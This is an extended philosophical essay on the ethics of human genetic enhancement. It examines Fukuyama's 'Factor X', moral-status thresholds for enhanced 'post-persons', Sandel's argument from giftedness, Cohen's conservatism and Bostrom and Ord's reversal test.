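Shortly before he died, Thomas Jefferson wrote that nature had not made some people with saddles on their backs and others booted and spurred to ride them. In his 2002 talk, Fukuyama treats this remark as a factual claim that turned out to be true. He says women and black Americans had no political rights in 1776 because people thought they lacked the necessary intelligence or emotional character. Rights spread as people discovered otherwise, and anthropologists and molecular biologists have since found that human beings everywhere are much alike. In *Transhumanism*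 (2004), a magazine essay attacking the movement that wants to free people from their biological limits, Fukuyama describes the outcome as a red line that advanced societies have drawn around the human being.

Factor X is his name for whatever everyone inside the line has in common that earns them equal respect. To find it, we strip away a person's accidental traits, such as skin colour, beauty and even intelligence, and see what human quality remains. Kant thought it was the ability to make moral choices. Fukuyama refuses to identify it with any single ability, and describes it as a whole that reason, moral choice, language and emotion make up together. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

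1. People have equal rights because they share something that matters more than their differences.
2. What they share is Factor X, which cannot be reduced to any one of its parts.
3. The parts depend on one another, so altering one of them alters the whole.
4. If some people's nature changes, they and everyone else no longer share the thing that made them equals.
5. Rich families will buy enhancements first and pass their advantages on to their children.
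6. So humanity will divide into hereditary ranks, and people will stop treating one another as equals.

Steps 1 to 4 make a conceptual claim about why people have equal rights, while steps 5 and 6 add a political prediction. Either could be true without the other. If a government gave every child the same edit for free, no social ranks would form, yet the conceptual claim implies that the old basis for equal rights might be gone. Or rich families might breed a ruling class that had no more right to rule than any earlier aristocracy.

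Fukuyama supports step 3 by saying that if people never felt jealousy they would never feel love, and that if they weren't aggressive they couldn't defend themselves. This may be true of removing an emotion altogether, but it is much less plausible for smaller changes, since some people are already far less jealous than others and seem to love their families just as much.

### Who has Factor X

In a 2002 review of Fukuyama's book, the philosopher Neil Levy complained that Factor X is empty. He says that if people have a human essence because they have all the human capacities, then humans are human because they are human. This seems slightly unfair, because Fukuyama makes a real claim that neither reason nor emotion alone would be enough for equal respect. But Levy is right that Fukuyama needs to say which capacities support which rights. Fukuyama also needs to say how much of each capacity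 a person must have, and any answer to that causes problems.

If Factor X requires every capacity at roughly normal strength, newborn babies lack it, because they can't speak, reason or make moral choices. Some people will never be able to do these things. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, discusses human beings whose capacities and potential are no higher than those of the most psychologically developed animals. Nobody suggests that surgeons may kill such people for their organs, yet on this version of Factor X they lack the quality that is supposed to forbid it. If a small amount of some of the capacities is enough, babies may qualify, but so does almost anyone whose parents edited their genes, including the girl with the exceptional memory, who still reasons, talks, chooses and feels.

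A defender of Fukuyama could say that babies count because they have the potential to develop the missing capacities. But embryos have that potential too, and *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) points out that it is hard to explain why an egg and a sperm that have not yet met do not. The argument also doesn't cover adults who lack this potential. The defender could instead say that babies and these adults count because they belong to a species whose ordinary members have the capacities, but that would base their moral status on species membership instead of Factor X.

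According to a review of the book in Prospect, Fukuyama at one point concedes that Peter Singer probably has the logically stronger position in thinking that rights based on moral capacity can't follow the species boundary. But Fukuyama objects to the consequences of that position, because he fears that equal rights will not survive if people stop believing that all humans share equally in something unique. This prediction about politics gives no reason to think the belief is true. The reviewer holds that equal dignity was never an empirical fact and prefers to call it one of our "valuable fictions".

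Equality can be a rule about what people may do to one another, rather than a biological discovery or a fiction, and such a rule holds even when people differ a great deal. In a letter of 1809, Jefferson wrote that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people's persons or property, though Jefferson himself enslaved hundreds of people. Aristotle defended slavery on the ground that some people lack foresight and the ability to deliberate. If equal rights depended on people being alike in fact, his error would be to think that such people exist. But many people do plan badly, and it would still be wrong to enslave them.

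### Whether altered people can have dignity

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) separates two senses of "dignity". It can mean a moral status, in particular an inalienable right to a basic level of respect. It can also mean excellence or nobility, which some people have much more of than others. Bostrom argues that a posthuman, meaning someone with far better health, intellect or emotional control than any present human, could have dignity in both senses.

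Leon Kass mostly fears a loss of excellence. He predicts that once people master their own nature they will become like contented cows, and he cites the drugged citizens of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Bostrom answers that Huxley's citizens are not enhanced, because their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them. Bostrom is right about the novel, but Kass could reply that people who are free to buy contentment may do so anyway. Bostrom accepts that some people will make bad choices, and thinks education and persuasion are better remedies than a ban.

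Bostrom holds that dignity depends on what someone is and can become, not on their pedigree. He points out that a hunter-gatherer might think us posthuman already, with our telephones and long lives, yet we have not lost any moral status. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a hunter-gatherer's baby brought up today would use a telephone as easily as anyone else, so Fukuyama can reply that our underlying nature has stayed the same. A stronger argument is that if a man cheated or tortured the girl with the edited memory, nobody would need to see her genome before deciding whether he had violated her rights.

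Bostrom also considers the fear that recognising new kinds of people will take status away from infants, disabled people or the unenhanced. He compares this to treating the circle of moral concern as an oval whose shape we can change but whose area is fixed. He notes that Western societies gave full status to men without property, women and non-white people without withdrawing it from anyone. This is good evidence against a fixed area, but these groups were all asking for equality, so it doesn't show what would happen if newcomers had a good claim to more than equal status.

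### The prediction of ranks

Fukuyama imagines musicians giving their children musical ability and athletes giving theirs athletic ability, until humanity has split into something like separate types. He adds in the 2004 essay that once some families move ahead, others may feel they have to follow, but that people in poor countries probably won't be able to. George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, whom Bostrom quotes, go much further, predicting that posthumans may see ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter and that ordinary people may attack first.

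Bostrom doubts that such a war would have two sides, because people would have different enhancements in different amounts. He also notes that the tallest 90% of people could already kill or enslave the shortest 10%, but do not. Height is a poor comparison, though, because tall people do not go to separate schools or inherit the country's largest companies from each other. Rich people sometimes do, and they are the group that concerns Fukuyama. Race and caste, which are closer comparisons, are much less reassuring.

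Reason's *Transhumanism*, a 2004 reply to Fukuyama, argues that political equality can't have rested on human biology, because tyranny and slavery were common when nobody was enhanced. In its view, equality rests on laws that apply to the brilliant and the stupid alike, and those laws could cover enhanced people too. The article adds that genetic engineering may reduce inequality by giving some children the health and intelligence that others get by luck.

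Fukuyama has a fair answer to the point about history. Defenders of slavery nearly always appealed to natural differences between groups, and they had to invent most of the evidence. A future aristocracy with genetic advantages could cite real differences. Its members would be no more entitled to rule, but they might find it easier to convince themselves and others that they were. This danger is the most persuasive part of Fukuyama's case, but it doesn't count against an edit that mainly helps the people who are worst off.

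### Thresholds and degrees

Fukuyama also asks what rights superior creatures would claim. If they believed that they counted for more than us, it would be much worse if they were right than if they were mistaken. In "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009), Buchanan says that a being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right. Moral status is comparative, so two beings can both have standing while one has a higher status. An alteration could certainly raise a being's status from a low starting point. In "Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?" (2012), Agar gives the example of a sheep whose mental powers have been raised to the human level, and which would then deserve the protections we give to persons. The question is whether an alteration could raise a being's status above that of persons.

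The answer depends on how status relates to the capacities that confer it. In a hypothetical example, practical reasoning, the ability to act on reasons and to answer to other people for one's actions, is scored on a single scale. Nobody could really measure it with one number. A dog scores 10. Ruth scores 60 and Omar 90, both within the ordinary human range. Ines, whose parents had her genes extensively edited, scores 400.

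| | Score | Graded account | One threshold, at 50 | Two thresholds, at 50 and 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | counts for 10 | below a person | below a person |
| Ruth | 60 | counts for 60 | person | person |
| Omar | 90 | counts for 90 | person | person |
| Ines | 400 | counts for 400 | person | above a person |

On the graded account, status rises with the capacity, so Omar counts for one and a half times as much as Ruth. McMahan says he knows of no one who believes this about people. Most philosophers who base status on reasoning think there is a threshold instead. Anyone who passes it is a person, and passing it by a wider margin does not raise their status.

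With a second threshold, Ruth and Omar are still equals, but Ines counts for more than either. Agar compares this to a language school that tests students and places them in introductory, intermediate or advanced Spanish. Small differences in ability don't change a student's class, but large ones do. Following Douglas, he calls a threshold "strong" if no improvement beyond it matters, and "weak" if only very large improvements beyond it matter. In the example, every actual adult who counts as a person falls between 50 and 300, so both threshold accounts treat them all as equals. Our confidence that Ruth and Omar are equals therefore doesn't show which account is right.

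### Whether anyone could count for more than a person

Buchanan defends the single threshold. He thinks status depends on whether a being can hold others accountable and be held accountable in return, and that doing this exceptionally well earns no extra status. Someone who reasoned far better than we do would be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being" with a higher status. He admits that our failure to imagine a higher threshold doesn't make one impossible, but he finds the idea unconvincing until someone describes what it would require.

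McMahan also argues that a being could rank above persons even if persons are inviolable, meaning that others may not sacrifice them for a greater benefit. Hardly anyone, he says, believes in absolute inviolability. Most people would allow killing one innocent person if nothing else could prevent the murder of a very large number. Inviolability therefore comes in degrees, and a being could have more of it than we do.

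McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about people who merely have more of the capacities we already have. But human self-consciousness and reasoning emerged from improvements to capacities that animals have, and he thinks further improvements might produce something equally new. He suggests, for example, the ability to experience another individual's mental states directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view. This would surely make someone a better judge of what to do, but it is less clear why it would make her count for more morally. A doctor with this ability might treat her patients better, but that wouldn't make her own pain matter more than theirs.

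Agar suggests why nobody can describe the higher threshold. If a mental capacity confers the higher status, anyone who fully understood that capacity would already have it, just as anyone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can work through the main steps of the proof. So we should expect to be unable to describe the threshold whether or not it exists.

Agar then argues that a status higher than that of persons probably exists. We know of three levels of status, which belong to rocks, sentient animals and persons, and practical reasoning has no upper limit. It would be surprising if three levels lay within the range we can observe and none lay in the endless range above it. Agar adds that we ought to accept the sincere verdict of beings who reason much better than we do. He likewise accepts that 0.999… equals 1 because better mathematicians tell him so, although it still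 seems absurd to him.

This is thin evidence. Agar gives rocks a status of zero, so the examples contain only two steps up, and each step added something of a new kind. Sentient animals have interests, which rocks lack, and persons can also make claims and answer them. Better reasoning adds more of what persons already have. The comparison with mathematics is also too generous, because mathematicians gain nothing if 0.999… equals 1, while post-persons (Agar's name for beings who rank above us) would be judging in their own favour. They might be sincere, but so were many slave-owners. McMahan raises the same suspicion about us, calling a single threshold with all of us above it and every animal below it "too congenial to be true". He is right to be suspicious, but a convenient belief can still be correct, and Buchanan's account at least explains why persons count as they do.

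### An emergency with one helicopter

A flood has trapped Ruth and Omar on one roof and Ines on another. The pilot of a rescue helicopter can reach only one roof before both collapse.

If status is graded, Ruth and Omar together count for 150 and Ines counts for 400, so the pilot should save Ines. It would take seven people like Ruth to outweigh her. On the graded account, the pilot should also save Omar before Ruth, which shows how much inequality the account would justify among people who exist now.

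On Buchanan's account, all three have the same status. If numbers matter, the pilot should save Ruth and Omar, and if Omar weren't there, the pilot could fairly toss a coin between Ruth and Ines.

With two thresholds, the answer depends on the size of the gap. McMahan supposes, for illustration, that someone may kill one innocent person only if this is the only way to prevent the murder of about 1,000 others. He suggests that saving 900 or 950 post-persons might be enough to justify killing one of us, and that it might take saving 1,100 or even 2,000 of us to justify killing one of them. These figures make a post-person count for between 1.05 and 2 times as much as an ordinary person. The same ratios may not apply to rescue, since killing someone is worse than failing to save her. If they did, the pilot should save Ines rather than Ruth alone, but Ruth and Omar together would outweigh Ines,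 or tie with her if the ratio were 2. Agar expects a much bigger gap, closer to the one between people and sheep, in which case the pilot might have to save Ines rather than a whole village.

However, equal status does not guarantee Ruth an equal chance of rescue. McMahan's post-persons also live longer and are capable of greater well-being. If Ines could expect another two hundred years and Ruth another thirty, a pilot who thought them equals might still save Ines because she had more to lose. People already disagree about whether rescuers should count years of life, and enhancement would make that disagreement matter more. Buchanan's account protects Ruth more securely against being killed or used for Ines's benefit than against being passed over for rescue.

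Taken literally, Fukuyama's account implies nearly the opposite. If the edits have destroyed Factor X in Ines, she lacks what entitles Ruth and Omar to equal respect, and the pilot might leave her even if she were one of ten people on her roof. Fukuyama doesn't draw this conclusion, but anyone who makes equal rights depend on an unaltered nature needs a further argument to avoid it. Ines did not choose the edits, and she wants to live as much as Ruth and Omar do.

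### Whether creating post-persons would wrong everyone else

Emergencies like the flood are rare, and Agar worries more about "supreme opportunities", where sacrificing somebody would produce a great benefit. Scientists already perform lethal experiments on monkeys in the hope of curing human diseases. Post-persons might want to use ordinary people in the same way, and our close biological relationship to them would make us ideal subjects.

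Agar assumes that post-persons will treat us exactly as morality allows, and fears that morality will allow them to harm us seriously. On this view, the people in the experiments could justly complain about whoever created post-persons, but not about the experimenters. He concludes that because nobody has a duty to create post-persons, even a moderate risk of such harm makes it wrong to try, much as a moderate risk of climate disaster would justify cutting emissions.

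At present, doctors may not kill one person in an experiment to benefit others, even if the benefit would be enormous. Agar considers whether people have this protection because they can reason about what to do or because nobody else involved has a higher status. He prefers the second explanation because beings of higher status may generally use those of lower status, as when we feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys.

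These examples don't support his choice, because the first explanation fits them equally well. Carrots and monkeys lack the practical reasoning that persons have. The second explanation also has the strange implication that Ruth would lose her protection against Ines's doctors the day Ines came into existence, although nothing about Ruth had changed. So even if post-persons are possible, Agar has not shown that they would be allowed to use us.

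Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons are possible but disputes that creating them would be wrong. Agar had argued that we would get little in return for the harm, just as we would not give a monkey an expensive treatment for Parkinson's disease before every human patient had received it. Douglas answers that people often mistreat animals, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. On Douglas's view, the right comparison is with animals living among people who always treated them as they should, and those animals might fare quite well.

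Douglas also thinks that the harm could be outweighed. He imagines a world of animals without people, and a godlike observer who can add people to it. Adding them would leave the animals worse off, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives, and it is not obvious that the observer should refrain. Post-persons might likewise have lives so good that creating them would be justified despite the harm to us. The case is stronger if existing people become post-persons, because they would gain protection themselves. For a similar reason, Douglas (2013) argues in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* that although unenhanced people might become less immune to permissible harm, the overall distribution of immunity need not get worse.

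The godlike observer makes the choice look easier than it would be, because she has no neighbours to put at risk. People who created post-persons would be exposing others to harm without their consent, to create lives that nobody was owed. We don't normally let a couple seriously endanger their neighbours on the grounds that their future child will be exceptionally happy. If the enhancement were open to everyone, fewer people would have this complaint, but anyone who didn't want it would have to choose between taking it and becoming easier to sacrifice.

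## The value of what is given and what already exists

Fukuyama would have much less to fear if the state gave every child the same safe enhancements. Michael Sandel would still object, because he is troubled by the attitude that makes people want to enhance their children. He thinks they are losing the ability to appreciate what they receive without choosing it. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen wanted to leave some things alone for a different reason. He thought valuable things deserve protection simply because they already exist.

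### The drive to mastery

*What's Wrong with Enhancement* (Sandel, 2002), written for the US President's Council on Bioethics, set out an early version of the argument Sandel developed in his 2004 essay. He doesn't share Habermas's worry about the child's autonomy, since no child chooses her own sex, height or eye colour anyway. He also doubts that the main problem with drugs and edited genes is that they replace effort. Baseball fans admired Pete Rose, who had modest gifts and worked hard, but also Joe DiMaggio, who made excellence look easy. In Sandel's view, a player who takes steroids is striving too much.

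Michael Sandel objects to the wish to remake nature, including human nature, to suit ourselves. He thinks this drive to mastery makes people forget giftedness, his term for the fact that our talents and our children are not wholly our own doing. He takes the phrase "openness to the unbidden" from the ethicist William May to describe parents who welcome whatever child they get. May distinguished accepting love, which affirms a child as she is, from transforming love, which tries to make her life go better. May thought ambitious parents already let transforming love crowd out accepting love.

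With the additions Sandel made in 2004, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Our talents and our children are not wholly our own doing.
2. People who appreciate this tend to be humble, to accept limits on what they can be blamed for, and to share with those who have been less lucky.
3. Enhancement expresses a drive to master what we have been given, and encourages it.
4. As the drive spreads, the appreciation fades, and humility, limited responsibility and solidarity fade with it.
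5. So there is a serious objection to enhancement even when it is safe and fair.

Sandel argues that people are blamed for more as they gain more choice. A coach today can blame a basketball player for standing in the wrong place, and might one day blame him for being too short. Some parents of children with Down's syndrome already feel that others blame them for the birth.

Sandel's most original example concerns chickens. Farmers keep many laying hens in small cages, although hens like to roam. If geneticists removed the desire to roam, the hens would be less frustrated and would lay more eggs. Sandel expects us to find this disturbing anyway, and suggests the reason must be that even an animal's life is a gift, which we may not alter for just any purpose. The example is good because suffering can't explain the unease. But the edit would remove a desire whose satisfaction makes a hen's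 life good, and the farmer's purpose would be to keep her in a cage. Parents who edit their daughter's memory are trying to give her something, so someone can object to the hen edit without objecting to theirs.

### Insurance and solidarity

Sandel thinks one good reason successful people owe something to unsuccessful ones is that success depends on talents nobody earned. He compares this with insurance, where people who don't know which of them will fall ill pool their risks, and the healthy end up paying for the sick even if none of them is especially generous.

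Suppose 100 people insure one another, and ten of them will each lose 100,000. The total is 1,000,000, so each person pays 10,000. Then genetic tests show that fifty of them are safe, and those fifty leave. The fifty who remain include all ten who will have losses, so each now pays 20,000. The total is the same, but 500,000 of it has moved from people with good genes to people with bad ones. If testing went on until only the ten unlucky people were left, each would pay 100,000, the full amount of their own loss, and they would have no insurance.

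The example shows what happens when people learn their risks. Enhancement and gene editing would change the risks themselves, so the sums would be different. If nobody takes the test but fifty typical families have the risk edited out of their children, five of the ten losses would never happen.

| | Losses | People sharing them | Each pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows who is at risk | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
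| Fifty learn they are safe and leave | 10 | 50 | 20,000 |
| Fifty have the risk edited out and leave | 5 | 50 | 10,000 |
| Fifty have the risk edited out and stay | 5 | 100 | 5,000 |

Even if all the edited children leave the insurance pool when they grow up, the others pay what they paid before. A state can also stop people from leaving, as countries with tax-funded health care in effect do. Genetic choice therefore needn't damage insurance the way genetic knowledge can.

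Sandel could answer that the premiums were only an illustration, and that his worry is that people may stop wanting to share. Fifty edited adults who can't get the disease may vote against paying for research into it. They may also tell unedited people that their parents should have bought the edit. This fear is reasonable, but it is plainly unfair to blame someone who falls ill for a decision her parents made. Her genes are as much a matter of luck for her as they would have been before editing existed.

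The same is true of talent. A woman whose parents paid for her exceptional memory is no more self-made than an heiress, and she ought to know it, because there is a record of the purchase. Heirs do sometimes believe that they deserve their money, but genetic enhancement doesn't cause that belief, and the remedy is to tell them they are wrong. Sandel has a better case against adults who enhance themselves, since they can claim some credit for the result. Even so, public health services treat smokers and injured climbers, which shows that people can maintain solidarity with those who they know took a risk.

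Solidarity may also be worth less than Sandel supposes. The legal scholar Danaher, replying to Sandel and the philosopher Michael Hauskeller, agrees that solidarity is valuable but warns against overestimating it. A village where any family might lose a child to smallpox probably has a lot of solidarity, but nobody would refuse a vaccine to preserve it.

### Bad motives and missing givers

The American philosopher Frances Kamm replied to Sandel in a 2005 article and returned to his claims in *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement* (2006). She questions whether a desire for mastery motivates people to enhance, and whether such a desire could make enhancement impermissible. Most parents who want a healthier or cleverer child want the health or cleverness itself, and seek control only as a means to it. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics similarly objects that Sandel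 gives too little evidence that the people he criticises have such a desire.

Suppose some of them do. A surgeon may enjoy his power over life and death far too much, and he should still take out a burst appendix. His motive matters when we judge his character, but it has little bearing on whether he should operate. Sandel can reply that he is judging a practice rather than single operations, and that a practice can spread a bad attitude through a whole society. But then step 4 of his argument is a prediction that needs evidence.

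Kamm also questions whether accepting love rules out wanting particular traits before there is anyone to love. A man may hope to marry someone who shares his sense of humour, and still love his wife after a stroke takes hers away. Parents can likewise hope for certain traits and then love whatever child they have. Kamm's own worry about designing people is that designers lack imagination and would keep choosing from the short list of good qualities they already know. This is a real drawback of choosing traits, whether or not we regard them as gifts.

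Sandel's word "gift" raises another problem, because a gift normally has a giver. He says that giftedness is partly a religious idea but that people without religion can share it. Kahane (2011), in *Mastery Without Mystery*, doubts this. If God exists, nothing about a child is strictly unbidden, because somebody intended it. When the Moravian Church drew lots to decide whether couples should marry, its members thought the lots expressed God's will, so they weren't being open to chance. If God doesn't exist, a child's genes come from a process without any purpose, so there is nobody to thank and nobody's plans to defy. Humility towards that process is harder to understand than a believer's humility before God.

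Kahane is right about gratitude, but part of Sandel's idea is still right. A woman can recognise that she did nothing to earn her good memory, and be less conceited as a result, whatever she believes about God. But it doesn't follow that she ought to leave her memory, or her daughter's, as it is. Even real gifts rarely come with the condition that they be left unchanged. Someone who inherits her aunt's violin, for example, may honour the gift by having it repaired.

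Kahane also thinks that Sandel confuses mastery with wilfulness. Parents who choose traits for the sake of their child's welfare are following a standard they didn't invent, and they soon discover how much they can't control. Parents who wanted to impose an arbitrary will might as well pick traits at random, as happens in ordinary conception. Kahane adds that a ban on enhancement would itself be an attempt to control the future. This last argument is clever but doesn't prove much, because a country that sets aside a wilderness also exercises control, and the land still stays wild.

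Medicine is the most awkward case for Sandel because it is mastery of nature on an enormous scale. The smallpox campaign, for example, eliminated a natural virus from the entire human population. Sandel answers that healing a child lets her natural capacities flourish rather than overriding them, so medicine has a built-in limit. Kamm objects that cancer cells and poisons are also natural, so respect for nature can't explain why we may treat disease. Sandel's answer also needs a firm line between therapy and enhancement, which vaccines already blur. And the attitude he dislikes can be present in therapy and absent from enhancement, since a doctor can be arrogant about curing people, and parents who choose a better memory for their daughter may be anxious and full of doubt.

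Sandel ends his paper by saying that we may have to choose between shaking off our unease about enhancement and finding a way to re-enchant nature. Readers who can't re-enchant nature are left with good advice for pushy parents, much of which applies as much to violin lessons as to enhancement.

### Cohen's case for existing value

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. He argues that valuable things are worth cherishing, and that cherishing something means having a reason to regret its destruction, even if its replacement is better. Nobody who cherishes a Tintoretto, for example, would cheerfully trade it for a slightly better Picasso. Cohen is rejecting the view that paintings, institutions and people matter only for the value they contain, which implies that we should replace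 them whenever doing so would produce more value.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, use a story about Michelangelo to illustrate what Cohen calls particular value. Michelangelo has carved his *David* from a unique piece of material, and now realises that he could break it up and use the material for an *Eve*, which everyone agrees would be more beautiful. Someone who cared only about the amount of beauty in the world should tell him to go ahead. Cohen would tell him not to, because the *David* is worth valuing as the particular thing it is. Personal value, by contrast, comes from a thing's relation to the person who values it, as when a woman keeps her wedding dress although she could easily buy a prettier one.

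Cohen thinks we have reason to preserve human beings because they have a certain kind of value, and a further reason because "they are us" (a thought close to Bernard Williams's defence of loyalty to humans). He would hesitate to eliminate envy through a genetic change, since our faults are part of what makes us the creatures we cherish.

Cohen's argument gives preservationists a defense they have mostly lacked, one that doesn't require them to show that humans have an essence or that evolution produced anything especially good. It supports preserving our nature because that is the nature that exists. If our ancestors had evolved differently, it would support preserving that other nature instead.

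Cohen accepts that a large enough gain can outweigh the bias, though we should still regret what we lose, and he says that justice always overrides it. Pugh and colleagues point out that his own principles may even require some genetic enhancements, because he also believed that justice requires us to reduce the influence of bad luck on people's lives, and being born with few talents is bad luck.

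It is also unclear what an enhancement destroys. Michelangelo destroys the *David* if he breaks it up, but when parents have an embryo edited for better memory, everyone who existed before still exists. Cohen would have to say that human nature itself is a valuable existing thing, in addition to the particular humans who have it. Even then, one edit would hardly change it, so he could object only to editing on a very large scale.

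An adult who enhances himself isn't replaced either. Pugh and colleagues describe a husband, Charles, whose envy is wrecking his marriage and who takes a drug to reduce it after therapy has failed. He is changing himself to keep something he values. His wife isn't disloyal if she hopes he succeeds, though she might be if she left him for a less envious man. Pugh and colleagues argue similarly that All Souls, the Oxford college Cohen wanted to protect, has acquired plumbing and electricity without becoming a different place, but that a glass tower in the middle of the quad would spoil it. They call changes like the plumbing organic, and admit that they can't say exactly what makes a change organic.

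Some enhancements preserve existing value. A drug that stopped ageing would save people and their memories from destruction. Danaher, in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, goes further and argues that we may need biomedical enhancement to preserve our present values.

A deeper doubt is whether mere existence matters. In another version of the story, Michelangelo finishes the *Eve* without harming the *David*, and at once thinks of something better to carve from her. Pugh and colleagues find it much easier to let him recarve her. The new *Eve* exists as fully as the *David* does, so the difference seems to lie in the *David*'s long history with its admirers. Other philosophers also try to explain Cohen's examples without his principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, suggests that a thing's historical significance can be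 part of its value, which would let people who care only about value explain many of the cases. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts from the fact that we become attached to things that are part of our lives and are hurt when we lose them.

If either explanation is right, there is still a fairly strong case for preserving human nature, since it has a long history and we are strongly attached to much of it. But the case is weaker for some traits than for others. Few people are attached to their forgetfulness, or would grieve if their grandchildren had less of it.

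### The reversal test

Liberal critics often suspect that arguments like these are a disguised preference for whatever is familiar. There is evidence that people have such a preference. Researchers in California asked two groups of electricity customers, one used to a much more reliable supply than the other, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with the more reliable supply, about 60% chose the service they already had, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% chose the service they already had, and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

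Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe this experiment and propose a way to find out whether the same bias affects judgements about enhancement. Their main example is a safe and affordable way of making people more intelligent, and the test goes as follows:

1. Someone says that a small rise in average intelligence would make the world worse on balance, perhaps because people would get bored more easily or invent deadlier weapons.
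2. Ask her whether a small *fall* in average intelligence would make the world better.
3. She will almost certainly say no. She now has to believe that today's level is a local optimum, meaning a point from which a small step in either direction makes things worse.
4. Average intelligence could have had any of a wide range of values, and very few of them can be local optima. It would be quite a coincidence if ours were one.
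5. So she owes us a reason to believe in the coincidence. If she has none, we may suspect that she prefers today's level because it is today's.

Bostrom and Ord allow that someone might meet this challenge, and they consider four ways of doing so. One is to argue that evolution may already have found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. But evolution selected for reproduction on the savanna, where algebra was of little use, and large brains then required more food and made births more dangerous, drawbacks that matter much less today. Another is to argue that changing over may be expensive. This is a good reason not to make everyone four inches taller, since we would need new doors and clothes for no obvious benefit. With intelligence, they argue, we would bear the expense once and keep the benefits.

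The third answer is that the risks are too great. One reply is that uncertainty includes good surprises, since a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as clever as us could not have foreseen music or medicine. *Australopithecus* did, however, die out. Finally, someone may hold that we have a duty only to benefit people who exist or will exist anyway, not to create better-off people. But present people would also gain from more capable doctors and scientists, and none of them thinks it would be fine to lose a little intelligence by swallowing lead paint.

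A second version of the test deals with all four answers at once. In it, a poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage, but a permanent gene therapy can raise everyone's intelligence just enough to cancel the effect. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, which will leave them cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Nobody thinks they should add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise in this way, it is hard to see why causing the same rise directly would be bad.

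Both versions concern consequences and leave open whether enhancement breaks some moral rule, so they do little to refute Habermas. They may not refute Sandel either. Bostrom and Ord note that he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now, so he isn't simply defending the present amount. Kahane's examples are harder for him to answer. We could make children far more unbidden by choosing spouses by lottery and using contraceptives that failed at random, and presumably Sandel wouldn't want that. He must think the right amount of control lies somewhere between the lottery and current practice, but he hasn't said where or why.

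### How Cohen can admit the bias

Cohen openly says that he is biased towards what exists. But Bostrom and Ord are looking for cases where someone wrongly judges an option to be better because it is the status quo, and Cohen doesn't make that judgement. He can agree that the *Eve* would be more beautiful than the *David*, and that a cleverer population would contain more value than ours, and still oppose the exchange. He knows that his attitude means giving up some value and thinks this is worth it.

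Cohen can also explain why he resists change in both directions. At step 3 of the test, most opponents of enhancement have to say that our present state happens to be optimal. Cohen can accept that it could be improved and still resist changing it, because a change for better or worse would lose something valuable that already exists, although a change for the worse would obviously be worse overall.

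A critic can then object that if people overvalue whatever they happen to have, this habit may explain both the fondness and the appeal of Cohen's principle, and an intuition with that source doesn't deserve much trust. Pugh and colleagues are not fully persuaded by Cohen's answer, and think the objection is stronger against particular value than against personal value. That seems right. In a well-known experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, and about 90% declined to swap. Bostrom and Ord allow that a student who has become attached to her mug may be making no error in keeping it. But she would be wrong to claim that mugs are better than chocolate, and perhaps also to think that strangers have a duty to protect her mug.

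The poisoned water supply is a harder case for Cohen because it doesn't depend on anybody misjudging value. As the poison disappears, the existing level of intelligence will be replaced by a higher one, and hardly anyone would try to preserve the old level. Cohen could say that the old level has some claim to protection but the benefits outweigh it. More naturally, he could say that nothing he cherishes is being lost, because the same people will still be there, thinking a little faster. Either answer leaves him without a strong objection to a safe enhancement that has the same effect. He would have one if the cleverer people were newcomers who replaced those already living, since no gain in intelligence would bring back what was lost.

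## Whether belonging to the human species matters in itself

John Harris would not object to cleverer beings merely because they replaced us. In 2008, when the British Parliament was debating a bill to allow embryos that mix human and animal material, he wrote in The Times that radically enhanced people might found a new species, which would live alongside ours at first and might eventually replace it. "The end of humanity then is not in itself a concern," he says in *Who's afraid of a synthetic human?* He thinks we should be concerned with making sure that our successors are better than we are. *Humane Evolution* (2008), an Oxford ethics blog post about the article, adds that people traditionally imagine only two futures, extinction or humans much as they are today.

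Someone who disagrees with Harris could be making any of three claims:

- The human species has moral standing of its own, so altering or ending it can wrong the species itself.
- Human beings may favour one another over other beings.
- The continuation of humanity matters to people now alive, which gives them a reason to protect it.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a father can rescue his own child from a fire before a neighbour's without thinking that his family has rights of its own or caring whether his surname survives.

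### The standing of the species

Liberal critics deny that the species has moral standing. They start from the idea, set out in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, that a being has moral status when its interests matter for its own sake. The rest of the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Only something with interests can have moral status or rights.
2. Persons have interests, and so do many animals, because their lives can go well or badly for them.
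3. A species has no interests apart from those of its members.
4. So a species has no moral status and no rights.
5. So altering or ending a species is bad only through its effects on individuals.

Human extinction would still be serious on this view. A plague that killed everyone would be about as bad as anything could be, because of what each victim would lose. Even if people stopped having children, the last of them would grow old with nobody to look after them.

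When people talk about what is good for a species, they may only mean that it has many members, so such talk need not count against step 3. Suppose a breed of dog becomes very common because buyers like its flat face, but each dog struggles to breathe. The breed is doing well only in the sense that there are many dogs, and it is hard to see whose life is going better as a result.

Step 5 is less secure, because it doesn't follow from step 4. A cathedral has no interests, yet many people think that destroying one would be bad even if nobody missed it. Cohen could say the same about humanity. To rule this out, a liberal critic must also assume that things matter only through their effects on individuals, which a preservationist may reject. The preservationist would then have to explain why humanity's value, if it is like a cathedral's, should limit what parents may do for their children.

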